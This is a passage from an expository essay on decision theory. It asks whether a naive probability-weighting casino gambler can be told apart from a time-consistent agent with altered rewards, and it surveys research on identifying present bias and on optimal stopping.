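| (2, −2) | −1.4 | −1.113 | play |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.031 | play |
| (1, −1) | −1.1 | −0.475 | play |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.278 | play |

The agent makes the same choice as the naive gambler at all 13 positions that the gambler can reach, so an observer could not tell them apart by their paths in this casino, even after watching for many evenings. Entering is worth about 0.28 to the agent, and he follows his initial plan throughout.

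The agent would make the same choices with slightly different rewards. Its closest decision is at (1, 1), where playing is better by 0.031, so all 11 rewards could each move up or down by as much as 0.015 at the same time without changing any choice. This range of possible rewards matters outside the original game because, as Lazzati and Metelli show, two utilities that explain the same behaviour can have no optimal behaviour in common once the probabilities or payoffs change.

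#### How strange are these rewards?

The altered rewards always rise with money, as any plausible rewards should. Their most striking feature is on the loss side, where ending one stake down lowers the agent's reward by 1.1, but losing four more stakes lowers it by only another 0.8. He badly wants to get back to even, and once he is behind he doesn't much care how far. This is a familiar attitude, and it is enough to keep him gambling when he is losing.

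For the weighter, losing five stakes is about 4.6 times as bad as losing one, while for the agent who imitates him it is only 1.7 times as bad. The weighter keeps playing when behind partly because he gives a low weight to even chances. The agent has no such weights, so he needs a much more sharply curved reward to make the same choices.

The rewards for gains are harder to defend. The second stake won is worth 0.8, the third is worth 1.0, and the fourth is worth 0.7. I see no obvious reason for the third stake to be worth more than the second. Other numbers would have the same problem, because the gambler's choices at (2, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3) force any matching reward to curve downwards at one stake ahead, upwards at two and downwards again at three. Friedman and Savage allowed utility to curve upwards over some range of wealth, but they didn't have in mind a range as narrow as a single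 $10 stake.

The wiggle is weak evidence against the reward account, though, because it comes entirely from the gambler's narrow preference for playing at (2, 2). If α is 0.90, he leaves there instead. A time-consistent agent with rewards of 1, 1.9, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.0 for the gains, and the same rewards as above for the losses, then makes the same choices as him at all 15 positions, including those he never reaches. These rewards have no wiggle, since each further stake won is worth a little less than the last and no further stake lost hurts more than the one before.

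### Barberis's gambler without probability weighting

Barberis gives an example that needs no tailoring. He takes the prospect-theory value function with α = 0.5 and λ = 1.2 and sets δ to 1, which removes the probability weighting. This leaves a time-consistent expected-utility agent whose reward on final winnings is √x for a gain of x stakes and −1.2√x for a loss of x stakes.

This agent enters because doing so is worth 0.169 to him. If he wins the first flip, he leaves. If he loses, he keeps playing until he is one stake ahead, is back to even after round four, or runs out of rounds. He has a 5/8 chance of finishing $10 up and a 1/32 chance of finishing $50 down. Barberis attributes the appeal to the low α, which makes a large loss only somewhat more frightening than a small one. Without probability weighting, the agent also doesn't exaggerate the small chance of the large loss.

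A naive gambler who weights probabilities mildly can follow the same rule as the unweighted agent. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1.2 unchanged and δ lowered to 0.9, the two make the same choice at all 15 positions. Yet the naive gambler is time-inconsistent. On arrival, he plans to leave if he loses the first four flips, because he overweights the 1/32 chance of losing all five, but when he gets to (4, −4), he plays. He differs from the unweighted agent only in failing to carry out his plan.

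The unweighted agent makes the same choices as the main example's gambler with heavier probability weighting, except at (1, 1) and (2, 2), where the agent leaves. A small round-by-round reward removes these differences. *Inverse optimal stopping* is the problem of changing a payoff so that a given stopping rule becomes optimal, and *An inverse optimal stopping problem for diffusion processes* (2014) studies how to do this with a payment that depends only on when the agent stops. Such a payment would not be enough for an agent who values money at face value. With a fair coin, he would make the same choice in a given round regardless of his winnings or losses, whereas the naive gambler leaves after round three if he is ahead and plays if he is behind.

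Barberis's unweighted agent makes the same choices as the naive gambler at all 15 positions if he gets a bonus of 0.3 for leaving after round three or later, and nothing extra for leaving sooner. The bonus might be a meal voucher, or the feeling of having had a proper evening out. From round three on, he gets the bonus whatever he does, so his choices there don't change. Before round three, the bonus makes him stay. Playing at (2, 2) is now worth 1.666, against 1.414 for leaving, and playing at (1, 1) is worth 1.028, against 1. Any bonus above about 0.27 would have the same effect.

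This reward has three parameters: the curvature, the loss aversion and the bonus. The weighting account also has three, α, δ and λ, so parameter count gives no reason to prefer it. Barberis instead favours prospect theory because it also explains how people choose among risks outside the casino. The bonus has no such support, since it serves only to fit this one rule.

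## Inferring from stopping frequencies when payoffs are partly hidden

The agents so far do the same thing every time they reach a position, but real gamblers are less consistent. A man who is one stake ahead after round three may go home on most evenings but stay when a friend is still at the table. He knows why he stayed, but the analyst sees only how often he leaves at (3, 1), such as nine evenings out of ten.

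Economists usually represent the hidden reasons as taste shocks, which are random amounts added to the rewards for playing and for leaving. The gambler sees the shocks before each choice and picks the better action, so even a time-consistent agent can have a reason to depart from a plan. The shocks let the analyst use how often the gambler chooses each action to learn something about how much more one is worth, when she could otherwise learn only which is worth more. But to turn that frequency into a difference in value, she has to know how the shocks are distributed, and she doesn't observe the shocks.

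### Rewards that fit any frequencies

Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone cannot identify them. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that the analyst must first fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the payoff of one reference action in every period. Exactly one set of rewards for the other actions then reproduces the observed frequencies. This is true whatever she assumes, so a perfect fit is not evidence that her assumptions are correct.

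Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a version for any finite number of periods by working backwards from the last one. Their method applies directly to the casino. Suppose the naive gambler of the main example follows his rule nine times out of ten at every position and does the opposite otherwise. To match him with a time-consistent agent, set the reward for leaving to zero and give the shocks the type-1 extreme value distribution, the usual choice because it keeps the formulas short. If p(t, x) is the probability of playing at a position, the agent's reward e(t, x) for playing there has to satisfy

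ln[p(t, x) / (1 − p(t, x))] = e(t, x) + ½S(t+1, x+1) + ½S(t+1, x−1).

Here S is what the agent expects to gain at a position from being free to play on, compared with having to leave. With these shocks, S = −ln(1 − p), so the analyst can read it off the frequencies. It is 2.30 where he usually plays and 0.11 where he usually leaves. After round five it is zero. That leaves one unknown in each equation:

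| Positions | Usual choice | Reward for playing |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −2), (4, −4) | play | 2.20 |
| (4, 4), (4, 2), (4, 0) | leave | −2.20 |
| (3, 3), (3, 1) | leave | −2.30 |
| (3, −1), (2, 0) | play | 0.99 |
| (2, 2) | play | 2.09 |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1), (2, −2), (3, −3) | play | −0.11 |

The agent slightly dislikes the first flip but usually takes it, because he values the choices it opens up. His frequencies equal the noisy gambler's at all 15 positions. A wide range of rewards would reproduce a deterministic rule, but only one set reproduces these frequencies under the assumptions made here, which include the agent's discount factor. An agent who ignores the future has the same frequencies if his reward for playing is 2.20 wherever the gambler usually plays and −2.20 wherever the gambler usually leaves. Any discount factor between zero and the first agent's would also work, with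 its own table of rewards.

This construction works regardless of what produces the gambler's stopping frequencies. As long as the gambler sometimes plays and sometimes leaves at every position, a time-consistent agent with round-by-round rewards will match his frequencies, even if he is a naive probability weighter or decides by tossing a coin. In the coin-tossing case, the agent no longer has to be indifferent between playing and leaving to match him.

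Magnac and Thesmar show that an analyst has to assume the payoff of the reference action in every period, even though the casino evening has a fixed end and leaving is final. That assumption can matter even when it does not affect the fit. For example, the table above is also right for an agent who values his winnings at face value, because the coin is fair, but the two agents would behave differently if the coin became biased.

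### A task with a deadline

Matching is too easy when rewards can differ in every round, as it was for deterministic rules. A natural response is to require that payoffs come from the same distribution in every period. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study how much this helps in a simpler problem than the casino. Their agent has to complete a task, such as paying a parking fine, within T days. Each day she draws a payoff for doing the task, independently from a fixed distribution that she knows, and sees it before deciding whether to do the task that day. The payoff is negative if the task is a nuisance. If she misses the deadline, she pays a penalty the day after.

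The analyst does not see the draws or their distribution. She has the best possible stopping data, because she knows the exact probability that the agent completes the task on each day, given that it is not already done.

Here the agent may be time-inconsistent because of present bias instead of probability weighting. She multiplies a payoff s days ahead by βdˢ, where β measures present bias and d is the ordinary discount factor. (Economists usually write δ for d, but δ is already the weighting parameter here.) She is time-consistent if β = 1. If β is below 1, she values all later payoffs less relative to today's, so she puts off unpleasant tasks. A sophisticated agent foresees her future bias, and a fully naive one expects to have none.

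Each day the agent does the task if today's payoff is better than what she expects from waiting. Heidhues and Strack's first theorem is that the value of waiting never rises as the deadline approaches, so the daily probability of completion never falls. For a patient, time-consistent agent, this is because a later day leaves fewer chances of a good draw. They prove the same result for every level of present bias and naivety.

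A falling probability would contradict the whole family of models, but only if the data come from one person or from identical people. Suppose a fraction of a group always does the task on the first of three days and the rest always wait until the third. Among those who have not yet done the task, the probability of doing it drops to zero on day two and rises to one on day three. Pooling casino records from many gamblers could produce a similarly misleading drop.

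### Any present bias fits

The next two theorems give the converse. If completion probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and never fall, then for a sophisticated agent with any β and d in (0, 1] and any penalty, some fixed payoff distribution produces exactly those probabilities. The same is true of a fully naive agent if d is below 1 and missing the deadline carries a penalty. So completion data alone can never show whether an agent is present-biased, even if the analyst already knows d.

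In a two-day example, missing the deadline costs 8 and d = 1. Each day the task is cheap with probability 1/4, moderate with probability 1/4 and expensive with probability 1/2.

Suppose the task can cost a time-consistent agent 2, 7 or 10. On day two she does the task if it costs less than 8, so she does it unless the cost is the highest of the three. On day one she expects waiting to cost ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 7 + ½ × 8 = 6.25, so she does the task only if the cost is the lowest.

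Another agent has β = 0.5 and faces costs of 1, 3.5 and 10. On day two the penalty feels like 4, so she too does the task unless the cost is high. On day one waiting feels like ½ × (¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3.5 + ½ × 8), or about 2.56, so she does the task only if the cost is low. Whether she is naive or sophisticated makes no difference here, because both types correctly predict what she will do on day two.

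Both agents complete the task with probability 1/4 on day one and, if they have not yet done it, with probability 1/2 on day two. The present-biased agent finds the task easier but is more inclined to put it off. The analyst cannot see how hard the task is for each agent, so she cannot tell them apart.

With more days, changing one possible payoff alters the value of waiting on every earlier day, so it is less obvious that a suitable distribution exists. For the sophisticated agent, Heidhues and Strack place a lump of probability at each day's cutoff, the payoff at which she is indifferent. The day-to-day rises in the completion probability determine the sizes of the lumps, and their positions solve a chain of linear equations. For the naive agent, they guess the cutoffs, build a distribution that gives the right probabilities, and compute the cutoffs this distribution implies. They prove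 that for some guess, the implied cutoffs equal the guessed ones. Neither argument covers partially naive agents.

### How the assumed distribution determines the estimate

In practice, analysts assume a family of distributions and estimate its parameters along with β, which can produce results that look precise. Heidhues and Strack compare a time-consistent agent with a sophisticated one whose β is 0.8. Both have 30 days to pay a parking fine, and their costs of paying follow log-normal distributions with different parameters. The two agents' probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. If they have not paid before the last day, both pay then with a probability of just over 73%, so a rush at the deadline is poor evidence of present bias.

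Their other example shows what happens when the assumed family is wrong. The agent is time-consistent and has five days to do a compulsory task, with payoffs uniform between −1 and 1. Her daily probabilities of doing it are 0.258, 0.305, 0.375, 0.5 and 1. The analyst knows these numbers exactly, knows the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and correctly sets d = 1. She is wrong only about the shape of the distribution. An earlier draft, Heidhues and Strack (2019), *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, reports these best-fitting values of β:

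| Assumed distribution | β if naive | β if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.817 | 0.819 |
| Logistic | 0.757 | 0.761 |
| Extreme value | 0.561 | 0.570 |

The true β is 1. On day three, the value of waiting is the average of the positive part of the payoff, because on day four the agent will take any draw above zero and otherwise must accept an average of zero on day five. If payoffs were normally distributed with the right mean and standard deviation, a time-consistent agent would do the task on day three with probability 0.345, but the analyst observes 0.375. Because the task is now as likely to be pleasant as unpleasant, present bias would make the agent more eager to take a good payoff at once, and a β of about 0.80 would account for the difference. The analyst therefore attributes to present bias a difference that comes from the shape of the payoff distribution.

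She would not easily notice, either. The normal family fits very closely, and choosing the best of the three would lead her to conclude that the agent is naive and present-biased. In the published version, Heidhues and Strack find that estimates of β remain well below 1 with 30 or 60 days of data. In a variant with a truly naive agent whose β is 0.9, the estimates move further from the truth as days are added.

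Knowing the mean and variance of the payoffs doesn't, in general, help the analyst detect present bias. If the task is compulsory or the penalty is hidden, the analyst can add the same amount to every payoff, or multiply every payoff by the same positive number, without changing what a patient, time-consistent agent does. Such an agent can therefore fit any permissible record, whatever mean and variance the analyst imposes. Evidence of present bias would have to come from finer features of the distribution, such as its skewness, and analysts rarely know anything about these.

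A richer pattern of incentives may not help much either. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) consider a task with several deadlines, each carrying a further penalty, as with New York City parking tickets. The daily probability of completion rises before each deadline and drops after it, so Heidhues and Strack's proof no longer applies. But in numerical examples with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60, Heffetz and colleagues set β to 0.8, refit only two parameters of the cost distribution, and get almost the same pattern as with β = 1. With enough data one could distinguish the two values of β, but only by relying on the assumed form of the cost distribution.

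### From discounting to probability weighting

Heidhues and Strack's theorems are about discounting and apply to the gambler only by analogy. They do not prove that every weighting function fits every casino record under some fixed distribution of shocks. The deadline problem has no counterpart to winnings that move up and down. It also predicts that stopping becomes ever more frequent, whereas the naive gambler, when he is behind, keeps playing until the end.

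The analogy is still a reason for caution. In both problems, the value of continuing depends on how the agent chooses and on payoffs the analyst cannot see, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. An analyst who estimates the weighting parameter δ from stopping frequencies by assuming logistic shocks should therefore check whether the estimate holds under a different shock distribution. Heidhues and Strack's example suggests that a good fit would not show that it does.

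A time-consistent agent can match any noisy record, including a naive weighter's, so the direction that matters most here does not depend on an analogy with the earlier result for round-by-round rewards. Magnac and Thesmar's results do not include the reverse, that a naive weighter can match any time-consistent agent's frequencies. The reverse looks likely if the weighter's enjoyment of the current flip adds to the value of his best plan, since the analyst could then adjust that enjoyment at each position as before.

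### Fixing payoffs over time in the casino

Holding payoffs fixed rules out some records if the analyst also knows the shock distribution. In the casino, the natural way to do this is to assume that enjoyment of a flip depends only on the gambler's winnings, which leaves nine rewards to explain 15 frequencies. The frequencies of the gambler who follows his rule nine times out of ten don't fit this restriction. His winnings are zero at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), but the table gives rewards for playing of −0.11, 0.99 and −2.20 there. This rejects a time-consistent agent with fixed tastes and extreme value shocks, but not one with fixed tastes and some other distribution of shocks.

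This restriction can be combined with others. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses changes in choice probabilities over time to recover present bias, the discount factor and rewards for a sophisticated agent with a finite horizon. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) restricts the shape of the payoff function to identify the discount factor. For a gambler, the corresponding restriction might be that each further stake won is worth less than the last, which would have ruled out the wiggle in the rewards that matched the main example.

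### Variables that change the future but not today's reward

A more widely used approach is to find two situations in which an action has the same immediate reward but different later consequences. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Any difference in behaviour must then come from how the agent values the future. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of the cost of further drugs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then 100%. Patients who look ahead cut back before reaching that threshold, while those who ignore the future cut back only after passing it. If a prescription is worth the same to a patient in both of the situations being compared, the timing of her cutback reveals how much she cares about later costs.

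Abbring and Daljord show that even this restriction does not always identify a single discount factor. In one of their examples, 0.34 and 0.95 fit equally well. Changing the discount factor changes both how much the agent cares about a future difference and how large that difference is, so caring little about a large difference can lead to the same choices as caring a lot about a small one. Some optimal stopping problems avoid this ambiguity. The restriction also makes the model testable, which it was not before. It requires an assumption about rewards that may be impossible to check from choices alone, as well as a known distribution of shocks. If that distribution is left almost entirely unrestricted, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits.

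Present bias makes the task harder. Abbring and colleagues find that two exclusion restrictions usually narrow β and d to a finite number of pairs. But β and d affect choices in nearly the same way, so the data mostly determine their product, βd, and the two are hard to estimate separately. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for preference reversals, which define present bias.

Varying the odds while holding the rewards fixed would help identify a probability weighter. Suppose that in the last round the casino varies q, the chance that a flip wins a fixed prize, while a loss always costs one stake. With extreme value shocks, the log-odds that a time-consistent agent plays rise linearly with q, because expected utility is linear in probabilities. A weighter's log-odds follow a curve that is steep near q = 0 and q = 1. But a different distribution of shocks could also bend the time-consistent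 agent's line, so the analyst would have to know the distribution or vary the prize along with the odds.

### Asking what continuing is worth

Heidhues and Strack also consider an analyst who can observe how much the agent would pay, at the end of each day, to continue with the task or to be rid of it. For a tax return, this could be what she would pay to have someone else file it immediately with no effort on her part. These amounts help distinguish two reasons for delay. If she is waiting for a better draw, payoffs must vary a lot, and the value of waiting falls quickly as the remaining draws run out. If she is delaying because of present bias, that value falls more slowly.

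Their fourth theorem gives the exact set of β and d that fit such data. It assumes that the agent is sophisticated and that her utility is linear in money, but it assumes no form for the payoff distribution. The set can be large. In the earlier example of the time-consistent agent with two days, suppose the analyst does not know how bad the penalty feels but learns that the agent would pay 6.25 to be rid of the task after day one and 8 after day two. With d = 1, every β from just above 0.63 up to 1 still fits. At β = 0.7, for instance, costs of 5.5, 7.36 and 10 with a penalty of 11.4 give the same choices and the same willingness to pay.

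In Heidhues and Strack's example with uniform payoffs, five days of exact answers only let the analyst place β between 0.82 and 1.28, even if she correctly sets d = 1. (A β above 1 would mean a bias towards the future.) With 20 days of answers, she can narrow β to a small range if she knows d, but if she doesn't, she cannot rule out a β of 0.84.

Such answers can also be worked out for the naive gambler of the main example, leaving the shocks aside. Before the first flip, he is indifferent between playing and taking $3.18 to leave. After winning that flip, he regards playing on as equivalent to leaving $11.09 up, and after losing it, as equivalent to leaving $4.09 down. These two later values average $3.50, so a time-consistent agent who values money at face value and likes or dislikes each flip would have to dislike the first flip by 32 cents to give the same answers. The same calculation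 gives a dislike of 84 cents at (2, 0) and $1.05 at (4, 0).

If his dislike may vary from round to round, the reward account fits these answers perfectly and would fit any others that agree with his choices, so collecting more of them could not rule it out. If his dislike may depend only on his winnings, the three figures should be equal, because he is even at all three positions. They are not equal, so a few answers from one gambler are enough to reject this version of the reward account. This rejection assumes that the agent values money at face value. An agent with a curved utility of money would need a separate test.

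## Changing the odds, the number of rounds and the starting position

All the comparisons so far used a fair coin, five rounds and a starting position of zero. In that game, a time-consistent agent with suitable rewards makes the same choices as the naive gambler at every position the gambler reaches. If those rewards are what the gambler really wants, he should want the same things in a different game. An analyst can test this by changing the game, keeping the rewards fixed, and checking whether the two agents still act alike. Unless stated otherwise, the gambler below is the one from the main example, with α = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5.

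### Two stakes ahead with one round left

In the five-round casino, the gambler plays at (2, 2) and then leaves after the next flip, whether he wins or loses. He never reaches (4, 2). If the casino requires everyone to stay for the first four rounds, one gambler in four reaches (4, 2), where he is two stakes ahead. He then leaves, because leaving is worth 1.932 to him and the last flip only 1.650.

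No reward on final winnings allows both choices, except when the agent is exactly indifferent. To see this, suppose a time-consistent agent with reward u makes the same choices as the gambler. At (2, 2) he plays, and he leaves at both positions the flip can take him to. Playing therefore gives him u(3) or u(1) with equal probability, and he chooses it only if

½u(3) + ½u(1) ≥ u(2).

At (4, 2) the last flip has the same two results with the same probabilities. He turns it down only if

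½u(3) + ½u(1) ≤ u(2).

Both inequalities can hold only if the two sides are equal. The rewards that matched the gambler earlier satisfy the first inequality strictly, so an agent with those rewards plays at (4, 2). The two accounts therefore make opposite predictions there.

The gambler in effect accepts a bet at (2, 2) and refuses the identical bet at (4, 2). The two bets look different to him because at (2, 2) he wrongly expects to play again if he wins. A sophisticated weighter would refuse both bets, so the gambler's naivety, combined with his weighting, distinguishes him from a time-consistent agent.

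A round-by-round reward can produce both choices. For example, suppose Barberis's unweighted agent gets a bonus of 0.3 for leaving after round three or later. He plays at (2, 2) to earn the bonus. At (4, 2) he has already earned it, so he stops because he dislikes the flip itself.

Random taste shocks make it valuable to keep one's options open, which could explain a small difference between the two positions but not a large one. Suppose the gambler follows his rule nine times out of ten, so that he leaves 90% of the time at (4, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 1) and plays 90% of the time at (2, 2). With extreme value shocks and a fixed reward on final winnings, a time-consistent agent who left that often at the first three positions would play at (2, 2) about 11% of the time.

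The test works only if the gambler still counts his winnings from the money he walked in with. If the casino hands him $20 at the door and offers one flip, he may treat the $20 as his starting point. He would refuse that flip too, but so would an agent with the matching rewards who counted from the same point.

The analyst also has to observe the choice at (4, 2). In *Eliciting Stopping Times*, Ebert and Voigt (2023) collected complete stopping rules for up to five fair bets. They showed people a triangle of balls representing every position and had them mark where they would stop. This method covers positions that the observed paths don't reach. But a naive weighter who fills in the triangle before the first flip reports his plan, and this gambler's plan on entry is to play at (4, 2).

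The test also fails for some naive weighters. One with an α of 0.90 leaves at (2, 2) as well, and an agent whose reward for gains flattens smoothly matches his choices at all 15 positions.

### One round, five rounds and six rounds

The gambler refuses a single flip, which is worth −0.177 to him, but enters a casino that offers up to five. An agent with the matching rewards does the same, so this behavior does not require probability weighting, although Barberis explains entry by the skewed distribution of winnings that the gambler plans to build. For this agent, a single flip gives 1 or −1.1 with equal probability, an average of −0.05, while entering is worth about 0.28. He enters for the chance to keep playing after a loss until he is back to even. Barberis's agent without probability weighting also refuses one flip, which is worth −0.1 to him, and enters for five, which is worth 0.169.

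Refusing a single fair bet but accepting a sequence of them rules out the textbook version of the reward account, in which each additional dollar is worth less than the last. An agent with those rewards refuses every fair gamble, however many rounds it has. Beyond that, the pattern shows only that a sequence offers choices that a single bet lacks, and many kinds of agent can value those choices.

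Offering an unexpected extra round does not distinguish the two agents either. Hu and colleagues ask whether a gambler would play one more round than he had agreed to, and find that it depends on whether he is ahead or behind. In the five-round casino, anyone still present at closing time is behind, so the naive gambler accepts the extra flip. The time-consistent agent can accept it too. This requires only lowering his reward at three stakes down from −1.6 to −1.61, to break a tie, and choosing a suitable reward for six stakes down, which the original game left open.

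Announcing a sixth round at the start turns out to be much more informative. Suppose the gambler wins his first three flips:

| Rounds in the evening | Position | Value of leaving | Best plan that plays | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (3, 3) | 2.840 | 2.728 | leave |
| 6 | (3, 3) | 2.840 | 2.865 | play |
| 6 | (4, 4) | 3.732 | 3.625 | leave |
| 6 | (4, 2) | 1.932 | 1.812 | leave |

With six rounds, he plays at (3, 3) because he now has a one-in-eight chance of finishing six stakes ahead. He then leaves after round four, whether he wins or loses that flip. Adding the sixth round changes his choice after round three, even though he leaves before reaching it.

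This rules out more than the starting-position test does. Let r be any round-by-round reward that is the same in both evenings. Taking one flip at (3, 3) and then leaving earns the agent, on average,

r(3, 3, play) + ½r(4, 4, leave) + ½r(4, 2, leave).

In the six-round evening he does this, so it must be worth at least as much to him as leaving at (3, 3). In the five-round evening he could do it too, but he leaves at once, so it must be worth no more than leaving. Again, both can be true only if he is indifferent. A naive agent, unlike a time-consistent one, can value an option he will not use, because he wrongly expects to use it.

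This test needs only ordinary records of paths, since the gambler reaches every position in the table by himself. It also works for the gambler with α = 0.90. With five rounds, he leaves at (3, 3). With six, he plays there, since playing is worth 2.696 and leaving 2.688, and then leaves after either result. Adding one round can therefore expose a gambler whose entire five-round stopping rule had an unremarkable explanation. The margins are small, however, so a real gambler's choices would have to be quite steady for the difference to show.

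The reward account can pass this test only if rewards change with the length of the evening. It is enough for them to depend on the number of rounds left. Position (3, 3) has two rounds left in one evening and three in the other, so its reward can differ between them. Someone who cares how soon the casino closes might have such rewards, but he would have to enjoy the fourth flip more because there is a sixth, even though he is not going to play it.

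### Worse odds and skewed bets

Making the coin slightly unfair is enough to make the gambler and the agent built to match him choose differently. If each flip wins with probability 0.46, the gambler still plays after winning the first flip, because he values the plan to continue until his winnings are gone or the casino closes at 1.019 and leaving at 1. The agent values playing at that point at only 0.874 and leaves. A different reward might fit the gambler's choices with both coins, so this result alone does not rule out all time-consistent agents with altered rewards.

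Ebert and Strack found a more general difference. They prove that a naive probability weighter never stops gambling, however bad the odds, if he can always construct a gamble that is small and skewed enough. In their model, the gambler's wealth moves continuously and randomly with a steady, possibly downward drift, and he may stop at any moment.

The first step is to show that at every level of wealth there is some tiny fair bet the gambler likes. Consider a bet that wins (1 − p)ε with a small probability p and otherwise loses pε. If he is comfortably ahead, both results leave him with a gain. Over such a small range his value function is nearly straight, apart from a possible kink, so a dollar lost counts for at most λ times as much as a dollar won. He accepts the bet if

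w(p)(1 − p) > λ[1 − w(p)]p, which is the same as w(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp).

The corresponding condition when he is behind, using the weighting function for losses, is

w(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp).

If some p satisfies both conditions, he also likes the bet when he is exactly even. The conditions mean that weighting has to be strong enough to outweigh loss aversion. For the gambler of the main example, p = 0.1 is enough: w(0.1) is 0.198 and has to exceed 0.143, while w(0.9) is 0.593 and has to be below 0.857. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and λ = 2.25, Ebert and Strack report that p can be as large as 7.2%, so the bets need not be extreme long shots. (A power value function is infinitely steep at zero, which their main proof excludes, but they obtain similar results for it separately.)

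The second step turns the bet into a plan. The gambler plans to stop if his wealth falls a little and otherwise to continue until it has risen by much more. This plan gives him the skewed bet that he likes, so he doesn't stop now. When he reaches the lower limit, he makes a new plan of the same kind, and he goes on like this until he is bankrupt. A downward drift doesn't change this, because over short enough distances the drift is tiny compared with the random movement, and the bet is nearly fair.

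Barberis's gambler stops because he has few rounds and can bet only on a fair coin. Ebert and Strack say such a casino "dries out of skewness". To illustrate this, they keep the same model but replace the coin with a bet on a single number in French roulette, which wins with probability 1/37. An agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates then never stops, however many rounds there are.

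The agent accepts the first spin because he gives the small chance of winning more weight than its actual probability. The usual payout is 35 times the stake, so a player loses 2.7% of the stake on average. The median weights raise the 0.027 chance of winning to 0.095 and lower the 0.973 chance of losing to 0.897. The win contributes 0.095 × 22.84, or about 2.18, and the loss subtracts 0.897 × 2.25, or about 2.02. By the same calculation, he accepts another spin whatever his winnings at that point, including when only one round is left.

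#### What expected utility allows

A time-consistent agent who cares only about final wealth behaves differently. Ebert and Strack's Proposition 1 concerns an expected-utility agent whose utility u is continuous and always rises with wealth. He stops any process with a sufficiently negative drift and small enough variance, at every level of wealth where u is "of exponential growth". This means that, after adding a constant to u if necessary, some exponential curve equals u at his current wealth x₀ and is nowhere below it:

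u(x) ≤ u(x₀)exp[c(x − x₀)], with c and u(x₀) positive.

If wealth has drift μ and variance σ² per unit of time, the exponential on the right grows on average at the rate cμ + ½c²σ². When μ is negative and σ² is below 2|μ|/c, this rate is negative, so any further gambling lowers the expected value of the exponential. The expected value of u can do no better, so the agent stops. The condition on u is weak, since every power or exponential utility satisfies it everywhere, including those that make an agent very fond of risk.

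The proposition does not give one game that rejects every utility of money, because for any unfavourable game, some utility may be steep enough to make the agent play. But an agent with that utility would leave some worse game, while Ebert and Strack's naive weighter leaves none. The analyst therefore has to keep worsening the odds, and a finite set of games can reject only utilities that are not too steep.

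The reward account still fails if we add a constant enjoyment of play. Suppose an agent values money at face value, gets enjoyment worth e from each minute of play, and loses an average of m per minute. Staying for an average of s minutes is worth (e − m)s to him. If m exceeds e, he leaves at once, whatever he has won or lost.

A single roulette spin would not reveal this difference, however. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject accepts a payout of 33 times the stake but refuses 32, because with a fixed bet he too has a limit. An agent who enjoys a spin as much as $1 and stakes $10 has the same limit, since the average loss is 81 cents at the first payout and $1.08 at the second. Raising the stake to $100 separates the two. The weighter's choice does not depend on the size of the stake, but the other agent now loses $8.11 on average at a payout of 33 and refuses. (Real people may become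 more cautious at high stakes, which this form of prospect theory leaves out.)

Ebert and Strack name one kind of utility function with which an agent would never stop gambling. It has a kink at his current wealth, with gains counting for more than losses of the same size, and the kink moves whenever his wealth does. A fixed utility function cannot have such a kink at every wealth level, because an increasing function can have them at only a negligible share of levels.

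One can also write the moving kink as a round-by-round reward by having the agent value each small win at, say, twice an equal loss. Over a short time the random movement is much larger than the drift, so the extra value of the wins outweighs the average loss. This agent is time-consistent and never stops, but he likes every small fair bet, including one that almost always wins a little and occasionally loses a lot. Ebert and Strack consider such an unlimited taste for small risks even less realistic than their own result. It is also easy to test by offering a 36/37 chance of winning $1 and a 1/37 chance of losing $36, which this agent accepts if the bet counts as small and the median weighter refuses.

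#### How far the theorem reaches

A naive gambler may never stop even when his bets are not tiny. *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2019) studies fair $1 bets in a casino that never closes. For many typical parameter values, a naive gambler restricted to plans without coin tosses never leaves, because he can aim for ever larger wins. In the main example, a plan to quit when one stake down or ten stakes up has a value of 0.80, and replacing ten with a hundred raises this to 5.35. But with fair bets, an expected-utility agent whose utility curves upwards everywhere would never leave either, so we still need unfavourable odds to distinguish the two accounts.

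Other assumptions matter. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that a naive agent in Ebert and Strack's setting may stop if he can randomise. Huang and colleagues obtain ordinary stopping with other shapes of the weighting function.

People do respond to the odds. *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey, 2024) reports an experiment in which 158 participants each decided when to sell six assets. Every asset started at a price of 100 and lasted at most ten seconds. The average price change ranged from zero to −20 a second across the assets. Participants knew each asset's average change and watched sample price paths before deciding.

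| Average change per second | Sold immediately | Held to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| −1 | 9.5% | 8.9% |
| −3 | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| −5 | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| −10 | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| −20 | 41.1% | 1.3% |

The never-stopping gambler would have held every asset to the end. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey confirm numerically that the median prospect-theory agent would also do this when there is a deadline. An agent for whom each further dollar is worth less than the last would have sold every asset immediately. A constant enjoyment of holding an asset fits the results better, because if people differ in how much they enjoy it, more of them will sell immediately as the odds worsen. But holding the fair asset loses no money on average, so anyone who enjoyed it enough to start should have kept it to the end. About 94% started, but only 19% kept it to the end. The results therefore count against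 the simplest versions of both accounts and show that never stopping describes people's behavior poorly, even though it clearly separates the two models.

### Separate lotteries

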